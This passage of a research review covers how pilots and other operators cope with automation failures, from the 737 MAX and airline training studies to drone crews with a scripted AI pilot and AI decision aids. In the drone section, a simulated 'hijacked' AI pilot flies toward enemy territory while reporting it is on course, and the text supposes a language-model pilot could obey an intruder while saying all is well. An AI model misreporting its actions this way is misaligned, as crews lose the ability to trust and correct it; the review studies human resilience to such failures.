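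Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian bureau named the repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB replied that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian bureau about MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before it activated. These positions are more compatible than they sound, because the Denpasar crew had shown that recovery was possible, but the other two crews that faced the fault did not recover.

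### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would notice the movement and correct it. The FAA's guidance allowed this assumption, and Boeing used it for all its models.

| Assumption | What the three crews did |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement | The surviving crew needed 3 minutes 40 seconds. The Lion Air accident crew never identified it. |
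| Pulling on the column is enough to restore level flight | After repeated activations, the Lion Air first officer pulled with 103 pounds and the aircraft kept descending. |
| Pilots promptly trim away the extra force | All three crews trimmed, but neither accident crew did so fully every time. |
| Pilots follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | The surviving crew did so after several activations. The Lion Air accident crew worked on the airspeed checklist. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches with the nose still trimmed down. |

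Boeing had checked its hazard rating with pilots in a simulator. According to the NTSB, the engineers moved the stabiliser the way MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger it. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop with no stick shaker and no disagreement between the instruments, whereas the airline crews had already had a minute or more of other alarms, most of which pointed to an airspeed problem.

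The optimistic assumption about pilots also affected the hardware. A "hazardous" rating would have required a failure rate below one in ten million, which generally means using two sensors. The assumption led to a "major" rating instead, which let Boeing rely on one sensor and made safety depend more on how pilots performed.

### Rehearsed responses and understanding

Like Boeing's test pilots, pilots in ordinary recurrent training usually know which emergency is coming. Inside Science reports that even when nobody tells them, they can often guess from the pattern of the session.

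Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three standard emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure at take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in its familiar training form and unexpectedly, as it might occur on a real flight. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely. The same pilots flew in both conditions, so a general lack of skill can't explain the difference. They had learned what to do but had little practice in recognising when to do it. Landman, speaking to PsyPost (2018) about a similar experiment with surprise stalls, called such skills "brittle".

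Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in a 2018 experiment. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them had some experience with but did not fly for a living. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups of ten, except that they moved three experienced pilots into the comparison group to balance the two. Both groups practised the same kinds of failure for about 30 minutes of flying, with one engine failing in ten runs and the rudder failing in four.

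The comparison group knew in advance what would fail and flew blocks of near-identical runs. The other group knew only that something would fail, and flew the failures in mixed order, with the side, timing and wind changing from run to run. These pilots took longer to identify failures during practice, as one would expect given that they had not been told what would fail.

In the main test, pilots flew a circuit of an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nobody had practised landing in that condition. Below about 80 knots, the uneven thrust of the two engines rolls and turns the aircraft more strongly than the controls can counter. A pilot who understands this will land fast, or keep the power low and come in steeply. Adding power on the good engine is the natural response to getting slow, but it makes the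 roll worse.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine when slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage with engine power adjusted helpfully | 46% | 18% |
| Own rating of how well they understood the events (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

Four pilots in the comparison group lost control in the air, and three of them had responded to the roll by adding power. The two groups did equally well on a separate test of manual control, so the varied practice seems to have improved pilots' understanding of uneven thrust rather than their handling of the aircraft. Three pilots in the varied-practice group had briefly lost roll control during practice and may have learned from that, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

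A second surprise test showed no clear benefit from varied practice. The displayed airspeed slowly drifted below the true airspeed, a problem none of the pilots had practised. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to name it and the comparison group 136 seconds, a difference well within chance. The researchers included this test as a control and expected no difference, and nine measured pilots per group were too few to detect a modest benefit. Still, it was the test closest to what happened on Air France 447, and it gave no sign that varied practice makes pilots better at handling surprises in general. In the Berlin experiments, too, practice with one kind of failure did not help with another. Landman's pilots, however, could apply what they had learned to a new problem if it rested on the same principle.

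The pilots were tested almost immediately after practicing, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts. They also flew alone, and the failures were in an engine, a rudder and an airspeed indicator. Because no pilot had to work out what the automation was doing, the experiment is only indirect evidence about accidents like those of the 737 MAX.

### More hand-flying or better design

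Two sources suggest that hand-flying is not pilots' weakest skill, although many people in aviation call for more of it after accidents like these. The Air France copilots' lack of high-altitude practice supports that call, as does Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade. Casner, Geven and Recker (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, likewise argues that poor understanding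 may be a bigger problem than lost flying skill, and adds that airline pilots get few chances to fly by hand. If these sources are right, extra hand-flying in calm weather would mostly train the skill that pilots have best retained.

The case for better design is strongest where the fault is already known. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilot can pull. Training alone could not have made the original version as safe. For faults in general, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers test pilots' responses with all the alerts that a failure would produce. It also wanted displays that tell pilots which action to take first. After Air France 447, the BEA had similarly asked for a dedicated warning to help crews understand what had happened, but the European response was rated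 only "partially adequate".

A display can only show faults that its designers anticipated, though. Pilots have to work out the rest themselves, and the experiments suggest that simulator time helps most with this. I expect an hour of practice at recognising disguised failures to help pilots more than an hour of repeating announced ones, although no experiment here has compared the two over months of real flying.

 

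Regulators have filled some of the gaps in what crews had practised before the accidents. Since March 2019 the FAA has required US airline pilots to practise full stalls, recovery from extreme attitudes and hand-flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator. When it allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in 2020, it required simulator training that included a false angle-of-attack reading at take-off. Its 2022 guidance on flightpath management encourages airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand. But pilots can learn to expect the manoeuvres on a required list, as Casner and colleagues found with the old list.

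Another approach teaches pilots a short routine for handling surprise, in which they take a breath, call out the basic flight readings, form a hypothesis, and then act on it. This might have helped on Air France 447, because the aircraft was in steady cruise when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to do very little in the first few seconds. Pilots have much less time for the routine when an engine fails at take-off. Landman told PsyPost in 2018 that it was still unclear whether pilots need to be surprised or stressed in the simulator, and if so how much.

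## Drone crews working with a simulated AI pilot

Researchers at Arizona State University have studied crews in which two people and a "synthetic" pilot fly a simulated reconnaissance drone. Unlike an airliner's autopilot, the synthetic pilot exchanges messages with the crew, much as a colleague would. The researchers disable some of the equipment or make the pilot misbehave, then see whether the crew can still do its job.

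### The task and the pilot

A crew has 40 minutes to photograph as many ground targets as possible, and most missions contain 11 to 13 of them. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits along it, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera. No crew member has all the information, and they can share it only by text message.

Each target requires the same sequence of messages. The navigator sends the pilot details of the target (information). The pilot and the photographer then agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera (negotiation). After taking the photo, the photographer tells the others whether it is good (feedback), and the crew either moves on or tries again. For each target, the crew starts with an efficiency score of 1,000 and loses one point for every second the drone spends near the target, plus 200 points for a missed photo.

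Only one of the four main experiments used real software as the pilot.

| Experiment | Crews | Who played the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of believing that the pilot is an AI | 20 | An ordinary participant in another room, whom the researchers described to half the crews as software |
| Comparison of pilots | 30 | Software in ten crews, a novice in ten and a trained researcher in ten |
| Response to failures | 22 | A trained researcher imitating the software |
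| Crew training | 30 | A trained researcher imitating the software |

Researchers can use a hidden person as the pilot to produce the same failure at the same moment for every crew, but the method depends on the crew believing that the pilot is software. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, report that in the belief experiment, 90% of the navigators and photographers who had heard that the pilot was software later said they had suspected a human. They think asking the question hinted at the answer. The hidden pilot in that experiment also wrote freely, while in the later experiments the researchers kept to a script and a restricted vocabulary, which was probably more convincing.

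Crews who were told that the pilot was software rated it a better team member than the other crews did and were keener to work with it again. Their mission scores matched those of the other crews, but according to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019), they planned less and handled individual targets less efficiently.

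### Software, novice and expert pilots

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. It could fly the drone and hold a simple conversation about targets, but it misunderstood ambiguous or cryptic messages, so the researchers gave its human partners message templates. Cooke and colleagues compared the software pilot with a novice and an expert. The expert was a researcher who followed a script for when to ask for information and when to pass it on.

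| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency score per target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The expert's crews did best on every measure. Crews with the software pilot did about as well as the novices' crews on the overall mission score (the difference was within chance), but they were less efficient at individual targets. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, concluded from this comparison that software could serve as a full team member but needs to get better at teamwork. The expert's crews also improved from mission to mission, while the crews with the software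 pilot got worse.

In earlier tests with simple programs in the other two roles, the software pilot averaged 889 over 120 runs, well above the novices' 765. With human partners it averaged 608, and its results varied about three times as much as the novices' did. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, since the software stopped responding altogether in four missions. Still, tests with predictable partners alone would not have shown that the software scored below the novices when working with people.

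The missions also included surprises, such as a new target that was not in the plan. The odds of handling one successfully were about four times as high for crews with an expert as for crews with a novice. Crews with the software pilot did no better than those with a novice, and perhaps slightly worse.

The researchers explain much of this pattern by entrainment, in which the timing and content of one member's messages gradually shape how the others communicate. The software pilot could identify what it needed but seldom anticipated what its partners needed. Its partners in turn volunteered less information and repeated their requests more often. The expert asked for and supplied information at the right moment, and the rest of the crew began to do the same.

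Part of the software result has a simpler explanation. People have good reason to write less when they must use a template and their partner may malfunction if they don't. The experiment also changed the pilot's language ability, flying skill and sense of timing all at once, so it can't show how much of the difference came from entrainment. The training experiment described below is a better test.

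### Coordination that is neither rigid nor unstable

The same comparison produced a finding about how regular a crew's communication should be. The measure of regularity, called determinism, comes from recurrence analysis, a method for finding repeated patterns in a series of events. For each minute of a mission, the analyst notes which of the three crew members sent a message. Suppose the navigator writes in minute 3, the pilot and photographer in minute 4, and the photographer alone in minute 5, and the same thing happens in minutes 12, 13 and 14. Minute 3 then matches minute 12, 4 matches 13, and 5 matches 14. These three consecutive matches form a repeated sequence, whereas an isolated match does not.

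determinism = matches that belong to a repeated sequence ÷ all matches

Determinism measures how much a crew's coordination pattern repeats, from 0% for a crew that never repeats a sequence to 100% for one whose pattern repeats perfectly. Demir, McNeese and Cooke give one example crew of each type, with determinism of 52% with the software pilot, 47% with the expert and 34% with the novice. They describe the software crews' coordination as rigid, the novices' as unstable and the experts' as "metastable", meaning that it held a pattern but could leave it when necessary. *Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) reports that both performance and situation awareness were best in the middle range between rigid and unstable.

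The idea makes sense, because a crew with a completely fixed routine has trouble rerouting information when a screen goes dark, and a crew without any routine loses time finding out who knows what. But the evidence is weaker than it first looks. The crews in the middle range were largely those with an expert pilot, who would have raised their scores in any case. Determinism also depends only on who wrote and when, so long silences raise it too. In the example crew with the software pilot, the high value came partly from minutes when nobody wrote.

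The failure experiment doesn't settle the matter. Demir, McNeese and Cooke describe one crew that overcame every failure in its last mission, with a determinism of 48%, and another that overcame only one, with 54%. The gap is small, and they call the better crew's communication more rigid even though its determinism was lower, so these figures can't be used to set a target for real crews.

### Three kinds of trouble

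In the failure experiment, each crew flew ten missions in two sessions, one to two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures. After that, the researchers triggered failures at chosen targets.

| Trouble | What happens | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Display failure | The pilot's or photographer's screen loses flight information, such as altitude and airspeed | Get the missing values from someone whose screen still shows them |
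| Misbehaviour by the AI pilot | The pilot misunderstands a message, uses the wrong settings for a target or leaves before the photographer has taken the photo | Keep sending the correct information, or order the pilot back |
| Hijacking of the AI pilot | The pilot flies towards enemy territory while claiming to be on course | Notice the deception and alert an outside intelligence contact |

A crew succeeded only if it overcame a failure within a time limit, with no partial credit. Harder failures had different limits. The later training experiment used a similar set of failures, and crews had seven minutes for most of them and ten for the hijacking. To succeed, they also had to take a good photo of the target.

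Crews coped better when a display failed than when the AI pilot misbehaved. Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, suggest three reasons. A display failure is more obvious, the pilot's odd behaviour takes longer to recognise, and people may trust the pilot too much and themselves too little, and so let the problem continue. The first two reasons fit Bainbridge's view that automation should fail obviously. A photographer can see that a screen is blank, but has no such sign when the pilot reports the right course while flying the wrong one.

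Over the ten missions, crews overcame more and more of the display failures but fewer of the AI pilot's failures, and they did poorly against the hijacking. The failures differed in type and difficulty from one mission to the next, so the falling success rate with the pilot's failures may only mean that the later ones were harder. It does not show that practice with a misbehaving AI is useless. But repeated exposure to the pilot's failures did not produce the steady improvement that crews showed with broken displays.

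In *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, Lematta (2019) sorted 19 of the crews into three groups by performance. The best group overcame an average of 1.8 failures per mission, the middle group 1.4 and the weakest 1.1. Lematta also counted messages outside the routine exchanges about targets that had new content or a new combination of sender and recipient. The best crews sent about 46 of these per mission, the middle group about 22 and the weakest about 36. The difference between the best and middle groups suggests that trying new ways of communicating helps, but the weakest group's count shows that novelty alone does not make a crew effective.

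Moderate trust was also linked to the best recovery from the AI pilot's failures, and crews with too little or too much trust recovered less well. This is how *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues) summarises the result of *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021), which studied how trust develops while the technology fails. The result is a correlation, and recovering from a failure could itself affect how much a crew trusts the pilot.

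### Training the crew for failures

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training could improve these results. The researchers began with the three most effective and three least effective crews from an earlier experiment. Display failures seemed to require people to share information promptly. The AI pilot's failures seemed to require persistence, which seemed to depend on the right amount of trust, so that people would notice the problem without giving up on the pilot. The researchers designed one course around each need.

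Sixty people, aged 18 to 33, formed 30 crews, each with a hidden researcher playing the AI pilot. Each crew took one of three courses, with ten crews per course. Every course consisted of half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission.

- **Control training** covered the basics of the task and told people that the pilot was a computer program with limited language.
- **Coordination training** used a pilot that set a good example. In the practice mission it waited 20 seconds, rather than the usual 60, before sending information or asking for what was missing. The slides also explained who had which information and encouraged people to share it.
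- **Calibration training** aimed at calibrated trust by lowering expectations. The slides described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes, and said that dealing with it took persistence. In the practice mission the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the crew to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

All crews then flew five missions with the AI pilot following its normal script. The last four missions had two failures each. Four of the eight were failures of screens or communication links, and three were failures of the AI pilot, including a hijacking. The eighth combined both kinds and was excluded from the analysis.

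| Outcome | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Information volunteered, relative to information requested | Higher than in both other groups | Same as control |
| Efficiency at targets | Better than control | Not reliably different from either group |
| Display and communication failures overcome | Same as control | Same as control |
| AI pilot's failures overcome | More than control | No better than control |
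| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | Same as control | Higher than in both other groups |
| Longer questionnaire on trust in the pilot | No difference | No difference |

Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with display failures and calibration training to help with the AI pilot's failures. Instead, coordination training helped with the AI pilot's failures but not with display failures, and calibration training affected only people's answers to a single question about their trust. Those answers stayed about the same from the first mission to the last in the calibration group.

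The result for coordination training is encouraging but not firm. Each crew faced only three failures of the AI pilot, so the comparison with the control group is based on about 60 attempts, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in 40. The coordination crews were reliably more efficient than the control crews, but not than the calibration crews. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of entrainment, because the slides explicitly told people to share information. The results do support the idea that a short course, with a pilot that sets a good example, can change how people communicate for hours after the pilot returns to its normal behaviour.

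Sharing information promptly helped when the AI pilot misbehaved but not when a screen broke. When the pilot misunderstood a message, crews needed to keep sending accurate information, which those with coordination training already did habitually. A broken screen or a cut link required something new, such as sending a message through a third person or asking someone who did not normally supply that information. Coordination training had made the normal routine faster but had not given crews any practice in departing from it.

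Perturbation training is designed to provide that practice by disrupting a crew's usual way of coordinating so that its members have to find another. Research published in 2010 found that it prepared all-human crews for novel conditions similar to the display failures here. Johnson and colleagues did not use it because they wanted to test training delivered through the pilot's behaviour, but they suggest combining it with their two courses in future. It resembles the varied practice that helped the airline pilots in Landman's study land a damaged aircraft, and it looks like the more promising preparation for failures that require a new routine.

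### Why knowing an AI's limits may not be enough

When a partner fails, people have to notice the failure, know a way round it and be able to carry it out. Calibration training mostly addressed the first step, and it taught crews that the pilot made mistakes but not which ones or when to expect them. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people recognise failures better when they can predict how an algorithm works under particular conditions.

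The crews also practised with a different failure from the ones they later faced. In the calibration course the pilot was slow to answer, but later it misunderstood them, used the wrong settings or flew off towards the enemy. Judging by the Berlin life-support experiments, a warning and practice with a different failure were unlikely to prepare the crews for a hijacking.

The crews also had few ways to act on their doubts. Only the AI pilot could fly the drone, so a navigator who distrusted the pilot had to keep working with it or give up on the target. Trust matters most when it affects a choice, such as whether to accept a diagnosis or check it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and expect calibrated trust to be more useful where people can choose whether to rely on the AI.

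Calibration training may not have produced calibrated trust. The study measured whether trust held steady, not whether it matched the pilot's reliability. By the last questionnaire, the pilot had repeatedly misunderstood its crew and had flown towards an enemy waypoint while lying about it, so lower trust would have been reasonable. The crews with coordination training did report less trust than the calibration crews, and they overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control group did.

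A more recent experiment, *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of knowing about an AI partner in a different simulated reconnaissance task. Sixty people each flew an aircraft alongside one flown by an AI. They had to identify targets and hostile weapons without taking too much damage. One group of 20 first read a six-page document on how the AI worked and what it was good and bad at. Another group practised with the AI for one round, and the last group did neither.

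The two prepared groups were quicker to divide the work sensibly, with the AI's sturdier aircraft approaching the weapons. Yet average scores over four rounds were almost identical, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the unprepared group. The prepared groups did slightly better on a three-question quiz about the AI's behaviour, but the difference could have been due to chance.

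Part of the explanation is that the unprepared group worked out much the same strategy after a round or two. Many readers also took the lesson too far and left all the dangerous work to the AI. This was safe but usually limited them to about 1,300 points, because the AI could not identify every weapon in time by itself and earning the bonus for finishing early required the person to take some risks too. Several people in these two groups, neither of which had practised, avoided the AI's fully automatic mode because they did not understand it and didn't want to experiment during a scored round. People who had practised were more willing to use it.

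Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation, which seems sensible, although they did not test the combination. Their experiment shows that knowing an AI partner's strengths and weaknesses can change people's strategy without raising their scores. Because the AI worked as designed throughout, the experiment doesn't test how people cope when it malfunctions.

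### From scripted pilots to real ones

Participants in the drone experiments were mostly students and other people from around the university, who earned $10 an hour and learned the job that day. Professional drone crews would know the task better and might notice a strange course sooner, or they might have stronger habits to unlearn. With about ten crews per condition, an experiment can easily miss a moderate benefit, so the finding that calibration training did not help does not rule one out.

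The simulated pilot also kept to a script, ignored misspelt and unclear messages, and never learned from its partners. The AI in the experiment by Bowers and colleagues followed fixed rules too. A pilot built on a current language model could probably understand most of the messages that the scripted one ignored, so it should ask less often for information it had already been sent. It could still apply the right settings to the wrong target, or follow an intruder's orders while reporting that all was well. Its more fluent messages might make either problem harder to notice.

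Crews may need different training if the AI pilot interprets their messages correctly but still acts wrongly. Coordination training seems to have worked by getting information to a pilot that was slow to take it in, and sending the same facts again may not help if the pilot has already processed them. A useful next experiment would repeat Johnson's comparison using a language-model pilot and let the crew take the controls. This would also test calibration training more fairly, because people who had learned to doubt the pilot could act on that doubt.

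## Decision aids and chatbots used outside their competence

In the drone experiments, a researcher decided when the AI pilot would fail, but machine-learning systems also fail on their own when cases don't follow the patterns in their training data. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. In one form, covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same, as when a model trained on older defendants is used to assess younger ones. The system usually gives no warning of the resulting errors.

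### Judging familiar and unfamiliar cases

Most experiments on AI advice split a dataset at random, train the AI on one part and test people with the other. Liu, Lai and Tan argue in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) that this overstates the AI's performance, because the test cases closely resemble the training cases. They trained simple statistical models on part of a population and tested people on cases from inside and outside that part.

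In the first of their tasks, participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The models were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 for the first task and 26 for the second, so younger defendants were outside the training data. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The model for that task was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

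Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs and divided into six groups. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no AI help. The other five groups first studied five or six examples with the AI's predictions and explanations, and three of those groups also saw its prediction for every test case.

| Share correct | People alone, familiar | AI alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | AI alone, unfamiliar |
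|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people who saw the AI's predictions did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they still did worse at identifying professions but about as well as the AI in the two defendant tasks. The gap narrowed mainly because the AI got worse. In the release-terms task, for example, the AI's accuracy fell 13 points on younger defendants, while the accuracy of people working alone fell five. The test defendants were evenly split between the two outcomes, so the AI and the people working alone were both only slightly better than random guessing on this group.

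It is less clear whether people noticed the change. In the defendant tasks, participants' answers matched the AI's about ten points less often on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people recognised the AI was more likely to be wrong, but agreement also fell among participants who never saw its predictions. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups that did see the predictions showed no reliable fall. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that people and the model rely on similar clues for older defendants and reach different conclusions about younger ones.

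That would also explain why, with familiar defendants, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions about as often as with its right ones, giving a d′ close to zero. Discernment was much better in the profession task, where agreement was about 20 points higher when the AI was right, and in some groups 30 to 40 points higher on the short biographies. People can often tell for themselves that a text describes a surgeon, but nobody can tell from seven facts about a defendant what that person will do next year.

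On unfamiliar release decisions, participants who saw the AI's predictions also made the same mistakes as the AI significantly more often than those working alone. Liu and colleagues hoped interactive explanations would help, so they let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. In the defendant tasks, participants found this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it did not make them more accurate or less likely to accept wrong predictions.

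### Why unfamiliar cases can increase reliance

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) tested reliance under covariate shift directly and found that people relied on the model more when the data differed from its training data. The profession task showed a weaker form of this effect, with slightly higher agreement on the short biographies. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the AI because the text gave them too little information, which is a plausible explanation for both results. An unfamiliar case makes people less sure of their own answer, but they can't sense the model's uncertainty, so deferring to it seems sensible when it is least justified.

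People also have poor evidence for judging a model when nobody tells them whether its answers are right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people then go by how often the model agrees with them on cases they feel confident about. That works fairly well if their confidence is justified and the cases stay the same. After a shift, people are likely to feel confident about the ordinary cases, and agreement on those reveals little about the rest. People would also trust a model more if it repeated a common misconception that they held.

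When the AI's output is a number, people can adjust it instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Warnings and Endorsements* proposes that people make similar corrections in ordinary and unusual cases, even though the unusual ones need larger corrections. For example, a sales forecast might typically be 5 units too low on ordinary days and 40 too low on a public holiday. If a shopkeeper adds 10 every day, the adjusted forecast will be 5 too high on ordinary days and 30 too low on the holiday.

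### Lessons, warnings and scores

Chiang and Yin also found that telling people the model might perform differently on different data reduced their over-reliance under covariate shift. Letting them look at charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help. The plain statement may have worked better because the charts left people to draw the conclusion for themselves.

Their second study, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022), gave laypeople a short tutorial and then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Some tutorials were interactive and some were not, and they covered either machine learning in general or the specific model. After an interactive tutorial on the specific model, people who were good at the task relied less on the model where they could outperform it. No version changed how much the weaker participants relied on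 the model; knowing that a model can be wrong is of limited use to someone who has no better answer.

More demanding training doesn't necessarily work better. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) had people practise debugging an AI system, on the theory that examining its performance critically would teach them when to rely on it. Afterwards, participants relied on the AI less, probably because the exercise showed them its weaknesses early on, but they did not rely on it more appropriately.

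Warnings can still help when an AI consistently errs in the same direction. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Without a warning, users of a biased system can get into the habit of making the same mistake.

Another option is to have software detect the shift. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested a score that shows users how closely an input resembles the model's training data. People were more willing to act on a positive medical result when the score was high. They also learned from the scores and could later identify which inputs would score well. The overlap between their choices and the correct set, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of items in both sets divided by the number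 in either), averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion data. Someone who picked half the items at random, when half were correct, would average about 0.33 on this index.

People may not need to recognise wrong answers if they can recognise unfamiliar cases, which is easier. A person who became sceptical only when a case looked novel would get the benefit of scepticism without its drawbacks on familiar cases. This works only if the novelty is visible. A defendant's age is printed on the page, but a new scanner may change images in ways that affect the software and that people cannot see.

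### When an update moves the errors

People also face an unfamiliar system when the AI they work with is replaced by a better one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), using a game in which people decided whether to accept an AI's judgement that a product was defective. Players gradually learned which products the AI got wrong. Partway through, a more accurate version replaced the AI. If the new version made mistakes on products where the old one had been reliable, the team did worse than it would have with no update.

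Suppose an office uses an AI to read invoices, half of them printed and half handwritten. A clerk working without the AI reads 90% of each type correctly. The AI reads every printed invoice correctly but only 60% of the handwritten ones, so the clerk has learned to accept its readings of printed invoices and to read the handwritten ones without it. A new version of the AI is more accurate overall but misreads some printed invoices.

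| Correct out of 100 invoices | Printed (50) | Handwritten (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI alone | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| New AI alone | 43 | 46 | 89 |
| Clerk with old AI | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Clerk with new AI, old habits | 43 | 45 | 88 |
| Clerk with new AI, new habits | 45 | 46 | 91 |

After the update, the AI is nine points more accurate, but the team is seven points less accurate. The clerk's outdated habits account for three of those seven points. The other four would be lost even if the clerk learned the new pattern perfectly, reading printed invoices by hand and accepting the AI's reading of handwritten ones, because the AI no longer reads every printed invoice correctly. A different update with the same overall accuracy, 50 right on printed invoices and 39 on handwritten ones, would have kept the team at 95 without the clerk having to relearn anything.

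Bansal, Nushi and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the example, if the new AI still correctly reads all 30 handwritten invoices that the old one did, its compatibility is (43 + 30) ÷ 80, or 91%. Under the same condition, the alternative update would score 100%. Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. On datasets about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, the researchers found that ordinary retraining often introduced such errors, and that developers could avoid many of them with a small loss of accuracy.

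The score treats all new errors alike, although only errors in areas that users had stopped checking harm them. It also requires a fixed set of cases with known answers. A company that updates a general chatbot used for thousands of purposes has no such set, and each of its users has learned different habits.

### Consultants working with GPT-4

The experiments so far used narrow tasks and mostly amateur participants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group on realistic business problems. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what an AI can do. An AI can fail at something people find easy and succeed at something they find hard, so how difficult a task looks is a poor guide to whether the AI can do it.

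About half the consultants worked on a task that the model could do well. They developed an idea for a new shoe, with 18 subtasks ranging from brainstorming to writing marketing text. The rest worked on a problem designed so that the model would probably get it wrong. They used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a chief executive on which of a company's three brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to show clearly which brand was best, but details in the interviews pointed to a different one.

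In each half, some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after an introduction that included advice on writing good prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of work on the shoe task, compared with no AI | – | +38% | +42.5% |
| Correct answer on the brand task | 84.5% | 70% | 60% |

On the shoe task, consultants with AI also finished 12.2% more subtasks and worked 25.1% faster. Those who had scored below average on an earlier exercise improved most, by 43%, compared with 17% for the others. On the brand task, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, but graders rated their written recommendations more highly, even when the recommendations were wrong.

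The consultants were competent at the brand task, as the 84.5% shows, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their errors. If GPT-4 almost always recommended the wrong brand, their accuracy when using it is roughly the share of wrong advice they rejected, or about two-thirds. They were far from blindly obedient, but the advice still lowered their accuracy because it gave people who would have solved the problem alone an articulate argument for the wrong answer.

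The introduction did not protect them and may have made things worse. The harm is uncertain because, with about 125 people in each group, a ten-point difference between the two AI groups would arise by chance about one time in ten. The introduction taught people to get more out of the model, which is useful where the model is good, but gave them no practice in finding errors in a case like this one. A company that offers only this kind of course may be training its staff to rely more on the AI for every task.

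The brand task was a single problem, chosen because one model would get it wrong, so the 19-point difference does not estimate how much AI harms consulting work in general. That model was the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. Today's leading models routinely combine spreadsheets with notes and would probably solve this problem, so a consultant who accepted a current model's answer on a similar task would usually be right.

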